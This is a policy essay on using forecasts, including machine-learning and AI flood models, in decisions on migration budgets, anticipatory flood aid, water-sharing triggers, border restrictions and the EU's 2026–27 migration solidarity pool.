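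Kleinberg and colleagues argue that umbrella problems are common and that machine learning can help solve them. They studied hip and knee replacements among older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who will soon die. They trained a model on the insurance records of 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with about 4% of all patients. They estimate that giving this group's operations to eligible patients at lower risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year.

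Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, objects that predicting who is at risk does not show who would benefit most from help, which is a causal question that may take an experiment, or a natural event resembling one, to answer. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly addressed this by checking that the riskiest patients did not appear to need the surgery more than others. The objection is stronger for migration budgets. The town that expects the most asylum seekers may have plenty of empty flats, and the same grant could keep more people off the streets in a town that expects fewer.

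A good predictor can also suggest the wrong policy. Athey points out that hotels raise their prices as they fill up, so high prices predict full hotels, but raising prices would not fill a hotel. Similarly, crossings from Libya were high when rescue ships were most active, and some EU officials concluded that the ships attracted migrants. But *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration* (Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues, 2023) reports that rescue operations generally began after crossings had risen.

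### Do border and visa measures reduce migration?

Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues tested whether rescue ships attract migrants by forecasting how many people would have attempted the crossing without each policy change. They trained a model on attempted crossings before the change and on data about conflicts, commodity prices, exchange rates and air traffic, which policy at sea could hardly affect. They then compared the forecast with actual attempts in the following months, including those by people whom coastguards returned and people who died.

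Italy's rescue operation of 2013–14 and the charity ships that followed made no discernible difference to the number of attempted crossings. But after the Libyan coastguard began coordinated interceptions in 2017, attempts were well below the prediction. This is useful evidence that interceptions deter people and that rescue does not attract many. However, the method works only if nothing else important changed at the same time, and it could miss a small effect.

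*Strategic Choices of Migrants and Smugglers in the Central Mediterranean Sea* (2022) points out that Frontex's figures generally leave out boats that the Libyan coastguard stops. Interceptions therefore also lower the EU's count, even if the people returned to Libya try again the next week.

People may also switch to another route. Crossings to Greece fell sharply after the EU and Turkey made their deal in March 2016, although some researchers think they would have fallen anyway. Tafani and Riccaboni (2025), in *The impact of the EU–Turkey agreement on the number of lives lost*, estimated how many people would have used the other routes without the deal. They conclude that the deal diverted about 2,000 people to the more dangerous Central Mediterranean route from April to December 2016, leading to about 45 additional deaths. They argue that this undermined the deal's aim of reducing crossings.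 The deaths are a serious harm, but 2,000 people in nine months is very few compared with a fall of about 80,000 a month on the eastern route, even if the true number was several times higher.

The deal also affected some groups more than others. In *Revolving Doors*, Mesnard, Savatic and colleagues (2024) used each nationality's success rate in asylum claims to separate likely refugees from other migrants. They found that the deal mainly blocked likely refugees and diverted the others to different routes. A forecast of total crossings would miss this change in who crossed, which matters to the offices that decide asylum claims.

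The latest fall is no easier to explain. Detected crossings into the EU dropped by 26% in 2025, to about 178,000. Brussels Signal's *Illegal migration to Europe halves in two years* (2026) credits stricter controls and cooperation with other countries, but also the collapse of Syria's government in December 2024. According to Euronews (2026), the International Centre for Migration Policy Development, an intergovernmental body, concluded that controls and deals had not reduced departures from Africa and had only diverted routes for a time. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Routes in flux* (2026) mentions increases in crossings from Libya to Crete and from Algeria to the Balearic Islands.

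Switching between routes into the EU cannot explain a fall in the EU total. Some people may have gone elsewhere. Euronews reports that departures from sub-Saharan Africa to the Gulf states rose by 34% between 2024 and 2025, although nobody has shown that these travellers would otherwise have come to Europe. Others may be waiting in North Africa for another chance, and the yearly total does not distinguish them from people who have given up.

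There is less evidence on visas. Einsporn, who oversees the Robert Bosch Stiftung's migration work, gives the example of Senegal, where people wait up to two years for a visa appointment for Spain. An intermediary charges about €1,000 to shorten the wait, while smugglers charge about €600 for the crossing. These prices suggest that obstacles to legal travel push some people onto boats, but they don't show how many.

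Diversion also makes it misleading to test a border policy by comparing the targeted route with another one. Suppose a deal cuts crossings on the eastern route by 20,000, but 10,000 of those people take the central route instead. The EU receives 10,000 fewer people, but the comparison suggests a reduction of 30,000 because it also counts the rise on the central route. A government on the eastern route may still be satisfied with the deal. *Border Policies and Unauthorized Flows* (2021) observes that diversion can suit a single country while being worse for the EU as a whole.

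### Models trained under earlier policies

A model trained only on crossings to Greece before the 2016 deal would have kept forecasting large numbers after it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, discuss the same fault in American courts, where models that ignore recent reforms can overestimate the risk that defendants pose. They call such forecasts "zombie predictions", an existing term.

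Retraining on newer data can make a model forecast too few arrivals. Suppose governments have closed a route every time a war broke out nearby. The records show few arrivals after each war, so the model learns to forecast the same for the next one. A minister who trusts that forecast may leave the route open and have no beds ready when people come. More records of the same kind would not correct the model, because none of them would show a war without a closure. The Joint Research Centre's analysts can adjust for a policy through the class they choose, but they have to notice its effects on every route.

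### Forecasts that state the policy

A better approach is to publish a separate forecast for each policy under discussion. In the first example, the agency could have forecast 50,000 arrivals without the deal and 30,000 with it. Statisticians write these outcomes as Y(0) and Y(1). The deal's estimated effect is Y(1) − Y(0), or 20,000 fewer arrivals. This answers the legislature's second question if the agency has causal evidence for the difference.

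Researchers can check only one of the two forecasts against what happens. If the government signs the deal and 30,000 people come, the forecast for that policy was accurate. The other forecast, of 50,000, is for a policy the government didn't choose, so researchers can support it only indirectly, for example with a test like the one on rescue ships.

The agency also has to publish its assumptions, such as when a measure starts and how strictly guards will enforce it. When Sweden's migration agency cut its 2027 forecast by 23,000, it named the return programme behind the cut, so readers could see which assumption to watch. It is just as important for the agency to publish, before the vote, a forecast of what would happen without the new policy. Otherwise a minister could raise that forecast afterwards to make the policy look more successful.

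Finally, the agency can compare its forecasts with a simple baseline, such as the previous year's total. If 45,000 people came last year and 30,000 came this year, the baseline was wrong by 15,000 and the forecast of 50,000 was wrong by 20,000. This comparison does not show whether the deal worked, and a single year is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because the forecast might have been accurate without the deal. But if the agency's forecasts are also less accurate than the baseline in years when policy barely changed, the government's reaction cannot explain those errors.

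## Laws and funds that act automatically on a forecast

Anticipatory action gives people aid or protection when a disaster is forecast, before it strikes. The organisers set a trigger in advance and release the money when the forecast reaches it. Floods suit this approach well because sending cash to a riverside village does not change the height of the river, so anyone can check afterwards whether the forecast was right.

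Before the flood season, the organisers have to agree on five things:

1. The hazard, including how severe a flood has to be to count.
2. The forecast, including whose model they will use and how many days ahead it must look.
3. The trigger, usually a water level or flow and a probability of reaching it.
4. The money, including who holds it and how much each agency will get.
5. The measures, including what people will receive and who is eligible.

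### A flood scheme in Bangladesh

The UN tried this in 2020 on the Jamuna, a large river in northern Bangladesh. According to PreventionWeb's *Flood 2020, trigger analysis*, the UN's coordinator in the country and its global head of emergency relief approved the plan in late June. It specified what each agency would do and how much it would receive from the UN's emergency fund. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*, the plan itself, defined the hazard as a flow of 100,000 cubic metres per second at one gauge, which the river reaches about once in five years. The trigger had two stages:

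| | Readiness | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 10 days | 5 days |
| Condition | More than a 50% chance of that flow over three days | Water forecast to rise 0.85 m above the government's danger level |
| Date reached | 4 July | 11 July |
| Effect | Staff phone households to check their details | Agencies release the cash |

The World Food Programme (WFP) then sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to the mobile accounts of 23,434 households. More than half of the payments went out on 14 July, three days before the flood was forecast to peak at the gauge. In the previous year's flood, similar aid arrived 100 days after the peak.

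The approach has since spread. UN Bangladesh (2026) reports that aid organisations have set aside more than $20 million for 26 such schemes in the country, covering cyclones, heatwaves, cold waves and landslides as well as floods.

### What early cash achieves

WFP had planned to help 40,000 households in 2020, but it paid through only one mobile payment company and left out people without a working account there. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) used those people as a comparison group in *The Importance of Being Early*. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, they surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had paid and 2,235 that it had left out.

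Children in the paid households were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and the adults who answered reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. More of these households had evacuated people and livestock. In a smaller second survey, paid households were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. However, this was not a randomised experiment. The paid group had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on income before the flood. They also compared cash with no cash, so the results don't show whether the same money would have helped as much a month later.

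In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) studied that question with a randomised trial in 438 villages, 138 in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Some villages received cash within days of the flood peak, and others received the same amount a month or more later. Each household got about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh.

At first, the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and relied 6.8% less on coping methods such as cutting back on food. It also reported less depression and higher life satisfaction. These gains are unsurprising, because the other villages had received nothing yet. More importantly, the other villages did not overtake the early group after the later payments, and by the last survey the two groups were nearly the same. The early group therefore had an easier time during the flood and lost nothing afterwards.

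In Nepal, the first payments arrived two days after the flood peaked, so that part of the trial tested fast relief rather than aid before a flood. The organisers also chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, so the trial could not measure what happens when money goes to the wrong place because of a wrong forecast.

An earlier randomised study in northeast Nigeria, summarised in the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023), found that households paid before the flood invested more in productive assets than those paid afterwards. But the later payments came in early November 2022, about two months behind schedule, so the second group had only about a month to invest before the final survey in December. *Cash and Cohesion in Crisis* (Weiffen, Baliki and colleagues, 2025) found that early cash in camps for displaced people in South Sudan led to stronger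 shelters and less theft and conflict, but no substantial gain in household welfare. There is good evidence that fast cash helps, but weaker evidence that it must arrive before the flood peaks.

### Choosing the trigger

Suppose a forecasting centre reruns its model on 40 past flood seasons for one river, eight of which had a severe flood. The organisers can then check how each possible trigger would have performed. Suppose also that each activation costs $2 million.

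| Trigger (forecast probability) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total paid | Paid on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 4 | 1 | $10 million | $2 million |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 3 | $18 million | $6 million |
| 30% | 7 | 1 | 9 | $32 million | $18 million |

Lowering the trigger from 70% to 50% catches two more floods and adds two false alarms. Lowering it further to 30% catches only one more flood and adds six false alarms, which cost $12 million. The cost-loss rule can help decide whether this further reduction is worthwhile, but only after someone has put a value on helping people through one more flood.

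If the fund's budget is limited, a lower trigger means families get help more often but receive less each time. With $18 million for the 40 seasons, the fund can pay out $2 million each time with a trigger of 50%, but only about $1.1 million with a trigger of 30%. It also has to pay for staff and lists of recipients every year. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* describes these costs as hard to justify when the flood may not come.

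Organisers can also combine forecasts. Requiring two models to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses, while acting when either model gives a warning has the opposite effect. Before the 2020 flood season, the Centre for Humanitarian Data tested the two models used in Bangladesh on past records, separately and together. It looked for thresholds that would trigger both readiness and activation in the same floods, since a payment order is of little use if nobody has checked the lists. The organisers changed their thresholds as a result. The reliability of such tests depends on the past records, and in the table above a single flood makes the difference between six hits and seven.

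### AI forecasts, false alarms and misses

In March 2023, as Cyclone Freddy approached Mozambique, the charity GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages because Google's model forecast dangerous river levels there. Those villages did not flood severely. Some nearby villages flooded, but the charity could not pay people there because it had not enrolled them. It had also enrolled nobody far to the north, where it had seen that the storm would probably hit hardest.

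The money still did some good, because the recipients were very poor and 90% of them had lived through a significant flood in the previous year. But the charity could no longer spend it on the villages that flooded.

GiveDirectly designed its next trigger, for Kogi State in Nigeria, more carefully. According to *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025), it combined Google's river forecasts with detailed flood maps and paid when 20% of a community's area was forecast to flood. Staff also checked the forecasts against residents' daily reports of water levels. Between late August and early October 2024, 3,250 people received $105 each, before the flood peaked on 21 October. All 53 communities in the scheme flooded. But in two districts the charity had paused payments to check identities, and another 1,400 people got their money three days after the peak.

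In September 2025, a larger scheme in Nigeria's Adamawa State released $7 million. Its rules used forecasts from Google and the EU's GloFAS, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025). The flood came as forecast, but the rules called for 14 to 20 days' warning, and WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) describes a forecast that the flow would reach the critical level within five days. The scheme covered only four local government areas, while WFP counted 112 with floods in the region.

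In 2016, Malawi had the opposite problem from Mozambique, when its drought insurance failed to trigger during a real drought. The government had bought the policy from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The insurance was "parametric", which means it pays when a measurement or model estimate reaches an agreed level, without anyone assessing the damage. The model's estimate of the number of people affected was too low for a payout, because it was based on a slower-growing maize than most farmers had planted. The insurer later corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million, months after the government had declared an emergency.

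### The democratic case for a trigger

An elected parliament could set all five parts of a flood scheme by law, including how severe a flood must be to trigger payments, how many false alarms the budget can cover and how much each household receives. The model would only forecast whether the river is likely to reach the level that parliament chose. Many pension laws similarly raise payments each year by the inflation rate that the statistics office measures.

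Deciding in advance has democratic advantages. Nobody knows at that point which district will flood, so a minister cannot favour loyal voters. The minister also cannot wait for television pictures of the disaster before acting, because a trigger makes action the default, as *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* points out.

Delhi's air pollution rules show how restrictions can come late when they aren't automatic. The rules set a pollution level for each of four stages of restrictions, but a committee decides when to impose each stage. The Indian think tank CEEW found that on 13 of 17 occasions in 2025, the committee acted only after pollution had climbed well past the threshold.

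The argument holds only if elected representatives made the choices. UN officials approved the Bangladesh scheme in 2020, and it ran separately from the government's own planning. Legislators also need to know what they are voting for. A member of parliament who approves a 50% trigger without seeing a table of hits and misses may not realise that the trigger would have missed a quarter of past floods.

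### Rules that refer to a model's current output

The US government already relies partly on a forecast to share out the water of the Colorado River, which more than 40 million people depend on. The forecast comes from a conventional simulation, not AI, but the legal questions are the same. Every month the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, publishes a two-year projection of the river's reservoirs. In August 2025, it projected that Lake Mead would be at 1,055.88 feet at the start of 2026, about 20 feet below the trigger for a shortage. Western Water (2025) reports that, under rules from 2007 and later agreements, Arizona then had to give up 18% of its yearly share, Nevada 7% and Mexico 5%.

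The Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) set new rules for 2027 and 2028. Each August, the projected October level of Lake Powell, the upstream reservoir, determines how much water the Bureau of Reclamation plans to release. If the projection is just above 3,540 feet, the bureau first considers releasing 8 million acre-feet over the year. If it is just below, the bureau starts from 7 million. A change to the model that moved the projection by one foot could therefore change the planned release by 1 million acre-feet, or 1.2 billion cubic metres. The guidelines define the projection by the name of the bureau's study and its use of median inflows, but do not specify a version of the model.

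Flood triggers have the same weakness. If a new version of a model gives flows 10% higher than the old one, a trigger of 100,000 cubic metres per second corresponds to about 91,000 in the old version. The fund will pay out more often and for smaller floods, although nobody has voted to change the rule.

The risk is greater when a private company runs the model. In Adamawa, the International Rescue Committee used Google's forecasts to trigger cash payments to 3,000 households, according to Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments*. Google could change or withdraw the service, and users could not keep the old version running. Google's charitable arm also gave $4.6 million to the International Rescue Committee and GiveDirectly for such schemes in Nigeria. Google therefore has an interest in the schemes' success, which is a good reason for someone else to evaluate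 them.

A second, public forecast gives some protection. Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecast before the UN released the $7 million in Adamawa. But a second forecast is not always available. A specialist at the International Rescue Committee says that parts of northern Kenya had no flood forecasts before Google's.

### Releasing aid and closing a border

In June 2024, President Joe Biden restricted asylum at the US border with Mexico using a trigger based on recent counts rather than a forecast. The restrictions would apply when border agents encountered an average of more than 2,500 people a day between official crossing points over a week. They would end two weeks after the seven-day average fell below 1,500.

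In September, Biden changed the rule in two ways that made the restrictions harder to end. The Congressional Research Service's *The Biden Administration's Revised Proclamation and Final Rule* (2024) explains that the average now had to stay below 1,500 for 28 days before the restrictions could end. The government also began to count unaccompanied children of all nationalities, not just those from Mexico. From July to September the average was just over 1,800 a day, which was too high to lift the restrictions, although it would not have been high enough to start them.

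The thresholds also did little to distinguish emergencies from ordinary times. According to Forum Together, a US immigration group, the daily average had been above 1,500 for 58% of the previous 24 years. Announcing a threshold in advance also does not give a government the legal power to impose the measure. In May 2025 a federal judge, Rudolph Contreras, set aside the limits on asylum.

A trigger for closing a border would be harder to justify than one for releasing aid, even if the forecasts were equally accurate. A false flood alarm gives $100 to a poor family that did not need it that week, while a false alarm at the border may send a refugee back to danger, which nobody can undo. Whether a person faces persecution also does not depend on how many others cross in the same week.

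Border triggers are also harder to check, because closing a border changes the number of arrivals being forecast. Officials could not count hits and false alarms, so they could not learn whether they had set the threshold correctly. In *Predictable Disasters*, Ghani and Gordon argue that natural disasters are more frequent than conflicts, come with better data and lead more easily to political agreement.

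The action a trigger sets off matters more than whether it concerns migrants or water. A forecast of high arrivals could release money to towns that house asylum seekers, and a false alarm would leave some beds empty. Some coercive triggers are also easier to defend than a border closure. The strictest stages of Delhi's air-pollution restrictions ban construction work and keep vehicles out of the city, but they protect the health of the people they restrict and end when the air improves. The strictest stage applied for 15 days between January 2025 and January 2026. Delhi officials can also use a forecast to avoid restrictions. In April 2026 the pollution index reached 266, above the first stage's threshold of 200, but the committee imposed no restrictions because it expected cleaner air within days, News Arena India (2026) reports.

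### Safeguards

A law can name a fixed version of the model, so that the law's meaning changes only when someone amends it. Google DeepMind's release of the code and weights of WeatherNext 2 makes this possible for some weather forecasts, because a government can keep its own copy. But a fixed version also keeps its mistakes, as it would have in Malawi. A better rule would let the agency adopt a new version only after running the old and new versions on the same past seasons and publishing the hits, misses and false alarms of each. The people who set the threshold could then confirm or change it.

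A law or fund can also define the trigger by rarity, for example as a flow that the model itself produces once in five years. A new model that predicts higher flows throughout would then trigger payments about as often as the old one. This does not work well when the climate or the river is changing, since a flood that used to come once in five years may now come every three.

An expiry date forces someone to reconsider such assumptions. The 2007 rules for the Colorado River lasted almost 20 years, and by August 2026 both main reservoirs were at record lows. The states could not agree on a long-term replacement, so the new guidelines last only two years, and the Interior Department has to start work on the next set by October 2027. With a shortage already certain, the new guidelines replace Lake Mead's forecast-based trigger with a fixed cut of 1.25 million acre-feet a year for Arizona, California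 and Nevada.

Officials also need the power to override a trigger. The Interior Department, for example, can depart from its guidelines in extraordinary circumstances, such as to keep a dam safe. But overriding could become routine and bring back the delays that the trigger was meant to prevent. Aid money should therefore go out unless a named official stops it within a day or so and publishes the reasons. When a forecast reaches the threshold for a coercive measure, a minister should be allowed but not required to act, and should have to defend the decision.

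After the Adamawa payments, more than 50 people from government, the UN and charities spent three days reviewing what had happened. They called for several layers of triggers, a shared list of recipients and funds that carry over to the next year if no flood comes. *Nigeria*, the workshop report by the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), lists an early review of the scheme's rules among the strongest priorities. But if the organisers hold reviews only after payments, they will never examine a flood that the trigger missed. They should therefore also hold one at the end of every season without a payment.

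## How a migration projection feeds a binding EU decision

Regulation 2024/1351 requires the European Commission to consider the EU's yearly migration projection when it proposes how much help member states under migratory pressure should get. Ministers then settle the amount, so the projection does not release help automatically the way a forecast releases money in a flood scheme when it reaches its trigger. They have done this twice, for 2026 and 2027, and documents from the first round show that they argued mostly about things other than the projection.

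### The yearly cycle

The annual migration management cycle starts each autumn and has four steps:

| Step | What officials calculate | What someone has to judge | Who decides | Role of the European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report (Article 9) | Arrivals, asylum applications and returns in the year to June, and a projection for the next calendar year | How wars, smuggling and border deals will develop | Commission | Receives the report |
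| Finding of pressure (Article 11) | Each state's figures relative to its population and GDP | Whether its burden is disproportionate | Commission | No vote |
| Proposed solidarity pool (Article 12) | Past arrivals, projected arrivals, and the shares of people who get asylum or return home | How much help the states under pressure need | Commission | No vote |
| Final solidarity pool (Article 57) | Each state's "fair share", based on its population and GDP | How large the pool should be | Council | No vote |

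The European Commission used a method from its Joint Research Centre (JRC) for the projection in its first report, published on 11 November 2025. It also tested the projection with a network of national and EU officials who monitor migration.

States found to be "under migratory pressure" can draw on the pool and do not have to deliver their own contributions. States "at risk" get priority access to other EU funds and to help from EU agencies. States in a "significant migratory situation", meaning that migration has strained them over the past five years, can ask the Council to reduce or cancel their contributions.

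Governments can contribute to the pool by relocating asylum seekers, which means taking them over from a state under pressure and examining their claims. They can also pay €20,000 for each person they would otherwise relocate, or send staff and equipment. Each state's fair share is a percentage of the pool. Germany's for 2026 was 21.689%, or 4,555 of 21,000 people.

The Parliament has no role in setting the yearly figures. For this reason, the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2642* (2025), which set up the 2026 pool, opens by citing a proposal from the Commission but no opinion or consent from the Parliament.

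### Who was under pressure

In the first round, the Commission found Greece, Cyprus, Italy and Spain to be under pressure, using figures for the year to 30 June 2025. Relative to population and GDP, Greece had the most irregular crossings (over 60,000) and asylum applications (over 70,000) of any member state. Cyprus had only about 3,000 crossings and 5,000 applications, but on the same relative basis it ranked third for crossings and second for applications. Italy and Spain qualified because each received around 40% of the nearly 97,000 people brought ashore in the EU after sea rescues.

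Expectations about the future mattered more for the states "at risk". The Commission put Bulgaria and Croatia in this group partly because a large rise in arrivals could overload them. It included Finland, Poland and the Baltic states because Russia and Belarus might push more migrants across their borders. But being at risk does not give a state access to the pool. The data that determined who could use the pool were roughly one to two years old when it opened on 12 June 2026.

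Latvia complained that the Commission had relied too heavily on numbers, in a statement attached to the record of the vote on the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision on the establishment of the Annual Solidarity Pool* (2026). It thought the method gave too little weight to the cost of guarding a border with hostile neighbours.

### From 30,000 relocations to 21,000

The Commission proposed a pool of 30,000 relocations or €600 million for 2026. According to Antena 3's *UE reduce relocările de migranți pentru 2026*, a Romanian report based on Euronews, this is the least the regulation allows it to propose.

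Denmark, which chaired the Council at the time, described the bargaining that followed in a restricted note of 1 December 2025. The Council made it public in April 2026 as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026). A very large group of states wanted a smaller pool because the new rules would apply only from 12 June, which left 203 days of the year. Several of the states under pressure replied that more migrants arrive in the second half of the year than in the first. Denmark worked out what each argument implied:

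| Basis | Calculation | Relocations | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year | Legal minimum | 30,000 | €600 million |
| 203 days, all treated alike | 30,000 × 203/365 | 16,685 | €333.7 million |
| 203 days, adjusted for the season | Arrivals from mid-June to December in 2022–2024 | About 21,000 | About €420 million |

The 203 days are 56% of the year, but 21,000 is 70% of 30,000, so the seasonal adjustment implies that about 70% of a year's arrivals in the four states come after mid-June.

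On 1 December, Denmark did not yet see enough support for the higher figure. A week later ministers agreed on it, and on 22 December the Council adopted a pool of 21,000 relocations or €420 million. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, while Cyprus, Latvia, Portugal and Spain abstained. The remaining states formed a qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU population.

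### Spain's objection

Spain argued that the decision departed from the regulation because the pool was smaller than the legal minimum and several states had not pledged their share. It also objected that some states had received reductions before the Council decided on them. By Spain's count, the actual help came to 962 relocations and €74.66 million.

The pledges in the Council's decision bear out Spain's figures. At €20,000 per relocation, the €420 million divides up as follows:

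| Part of the pool | Value |
|---|---|
| Shares of the four states under pressure, which do not have to deliver them | €105 million |
| Germany and France, as relocations "or other forms of solidarity support" | €158 million |
| Reductions for Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia and Poland | €50 million |
| Hungary and Slovakia, which pledged nothing | €11 million |
| Pledges from all other states, and the rest of Estonia's share | €96 million |

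Spain's total matches the last row, minus €1.6 million in staff and equipment. It is less than a quarter of the official pool.

It is a little harsh to leave out Germany and France entirely. The decision lets states count asylum seekers who have already moved to them from a state under pressure, if both governments agree. According to Antena 3, Germany promised Greece that it would not send such people back and made a similar deal with Italy, so Greece and Italy are no longer responsible for them. But the Commission reports that the two countries had taken back very few of the people they had agreed to accept, so Germany gave up a right it had rarely been able to use.

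The legal dispute is over whether the minimum of 30,000 binds the Council or only the Commission. Spain pointed out that the minimum appears in Article 12, which governs the Commission's proposal. The Commission respected it and included a recital to that effect in its draft, but the adopted decision has no such recital. The majority had a reasonable argument that a pool for half a year need not be as large as one for a full year, but this does not answer Spain's other complaints. Slovakia wanted to contribute nothing, so its interests were opposed to Spain's, yet it agreed that the Council should have decided on reductions only after setting up the pool. It also found no basis in the regulation for the "other forms" of support.

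### How the 2026 outlook turned out

The Commission expected fewer irregular arrivals in 2026 than in 2024 on all the main routes. It thought the Central Mediterranean route would stay the busiest, with numbers stable or falling, and expected a similar trend on the Western Mediterranean and Atlantic routes. It expected further falls in the Western Balkans and at the eastern land border, and a fall in the Eastern Mediterranean, though it said much there would depend on events in the Middle East.

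The public version contains no figures or probabilities, so outsiders can check only whether the direction was right, which is an easy test to pass. After falling 26% in 2025, crossings could have risen by a third in 2026 and still been below the 2024 total. The Commission compared with 2024 because it was the last full year with data, although it says it also considered the 2025 trend.

Some results are already clear:

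| | Outlook for 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings on all routes | Fewer than in 2024 | Down by more than a third in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier |
| Atlantic route to the Canary Islands | Stable or falling | About 11,400 arrivals by the autumn, compared with about 47,000 in all of 2024 |
| Western Mediterranean route | Stable or falling | About 72,000 people entered Ceuta in two days in July, compared with about 17,000 crossings on the whole route in 2024 |
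| Asylum applications | Falling | Down 17% in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier |

The figure for all routes comes from the Commission's second annual report, as The Brussels Times summarises it. The Canary Islands figure follows from a letter by Spain's interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska. According to El Periódico de Ceuta's *España critica a la Comisión Europea por no considerar su presión migratoria*, he wrote that 2,500 recent arrivals made up 22% of the islands' total for 2026. He put the number of entries into Ceuta higher, at 80,000.

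It is too early to judge the outlook for the other routes, because it covers all of 2026 and Frontex will not complete its count for that year until early 2027. The sharp fall in the EU total suggests that most of these routes changed as the Commission expected, but the total can fall even if numbers rise on one route.

Entries at Ceuta could leave the outlook right for the EU as a whole but badly wrong for the Western Mediterranean route. If crossings elsewhere stay a third below their 2025 level all year, they will total about 119,000. Adding 72,000 for Ceuta gives 191,000, which is more than the 178,000 in 2025 but well below 2024. On the Western Mediterranean route, Ceuta alone would account for more than four times as many crossings as in all of 2024, provided Frontex counts the entries as irregular crossings.

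The Commission could have warned that such an event was possible, even though no yearly model could have predicted its date, because it attributed much of the expected fall in arrivals to cooperation with countries such as Mauritania and to tighter checks at departure points. If those checks stop, arrivals can rise within hours. The published outlook mentions that Russia and Belarus may send migrants across the eastern border, but it describes no comparable risk in the western Mediterranean. A scenario for a sudden loss of control at the Moroccan border would have been more useful to Spain than another assurance that numbers were falling. El Plural's *Bruselas urge a desbloquear la directiva contra el tráfico de migrantes* (2026) reports that, a week after the Ceuta entries, the migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, conceded that the EU would remain vulnerable as long as control depended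 on a neighbour's goodwill.

### The second round

The Commission opened the second cycle on 6 November 2026 and named the same four states. For Greece, Cyprus and Italy, it cited their arrivals in the year to June 2026. According to El Español's *La crisis de Ceuta mantiene a España entre los países* (2026), Spain would have dropped to "at risk" based on arrivals in that year alone. The Commission kept it in the higher group under a provision that lets it consider exceptional events outside the reference period.

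Grande-Marlaska had lobbied for this result. In his letter to Brunner, he protested that Spain would be the only country to change category and that the Commission would be penalising it for its success in preventing irregular migration. The Commission had good reason to count Ceuta, since a rule that ignored 72,000 arrivals for coming a month too late would be hard to defend. Brunner also pointed out that Spain accounted for about 20% of the EU's irregular crossings even without Ceuta, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas mantiene a España como país sometido a presión migratoria* (2026), an EFE news agency report.

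Spain had not needed to wait for the pool, because in September the Commission had granted it €114 million for the crisis, as Euronews' *La Comisión Europea concede fondos a España por la crisis en Ceuta* (2026) reports. That is more than the €74.66 million that Spain had counted as real money in the entire 2026 pool. For a sudden emergency, a fund that officials can use within weeks is more helpful than a yearly pool whose size ministers set in advance.

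The Commission did not publish its proposal for the 2027 pool. Diplomats told EFE that it was for 35,000 relocations or €700 million, according to ABC Color's *La UE acuerda 30.000 reubicaciones de migrantes y 600 millones en ayudas* (2026). On 3 December, ministers agreed on 30,000 relocations or €600 million. The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* reports that the Council expects to adopt the decision formally later in December.

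All six states in a "significant migratory situation" requested and received reductions. Five will contribute nothing, and Bulgaria will relocate ten people instead of its full share of about 305. Hungary and Slovakia have made pledges this time, worth €9.9 million and €5.9 million according to Digi24's *Acord UE privind migrația și azilul în 2027*.

Germany's pledge again overstates the help it plans to give. It consists of 5,000 relocations or equivalent help and €29.8 million, which together match its share of about 21.6%. But the German interior ministry told the dpa news agency that it planned to take in few or no additional asylum seekers from other EU states. It expects the EU to credit it for the burdens of previous years, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *В ЕС согласовали распределение просителей убежища на 2027 год*.

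### How much the forecast mattered

The legal minimum limits the influence of any forecast. Let N be the number of relocations that the Commission thinks the states under pressure need. It must then propose:

the larger of N and 30,000

The Commission has to propose at least 30,000 relocations, so a forecast can change the proposal only if N is above that minimum. If a forecast of few arrivals gives an N of 15,000 and a forecast of more arrivals gives 28,000, both lead to a proposal of 30,000. In the first round, the projection of falling arrivals may have kept N from going higher. Outsiders cannot check this because the Commission has not published a formula for calculating relocations from expected arrivals. The Council's decision lists the projection among several factors ministers considered, without giving any of them a weight.

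The changes made after the proposal are easier to trace. The cut from 30,000 to 16,685 was based on the calendar, and the increase to 21,000 was based on past arrivals. Neither calculation used the projection, which is odd because the JRC's model works month by month and could have estimated how many people would arrive after mid-June. Denmark instead used arrivals from 2022 to 2024. That was probably the safer choice, since delegations could check past figures more easily than a model's output, but it meant ministers did not use the forecast at the one point where it could have answered their question.

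The second round supports the same conclusion. The 2027 pool of 30,000 is not really larger than the 2026 pool of 21,000, which was a full-year figure of 30,000 adjusted to a shorter period. Between the two agreements, crossings fell by more than a third in six months, and then tens of thousands of people entered Ceuta in two days. Ministers still agreed on the same yearly rate. The Commission had proposed 35,000, perhaps because of Ceuta, because of a new projection or to leave room for bargaining, but ministers went back to the minimum.

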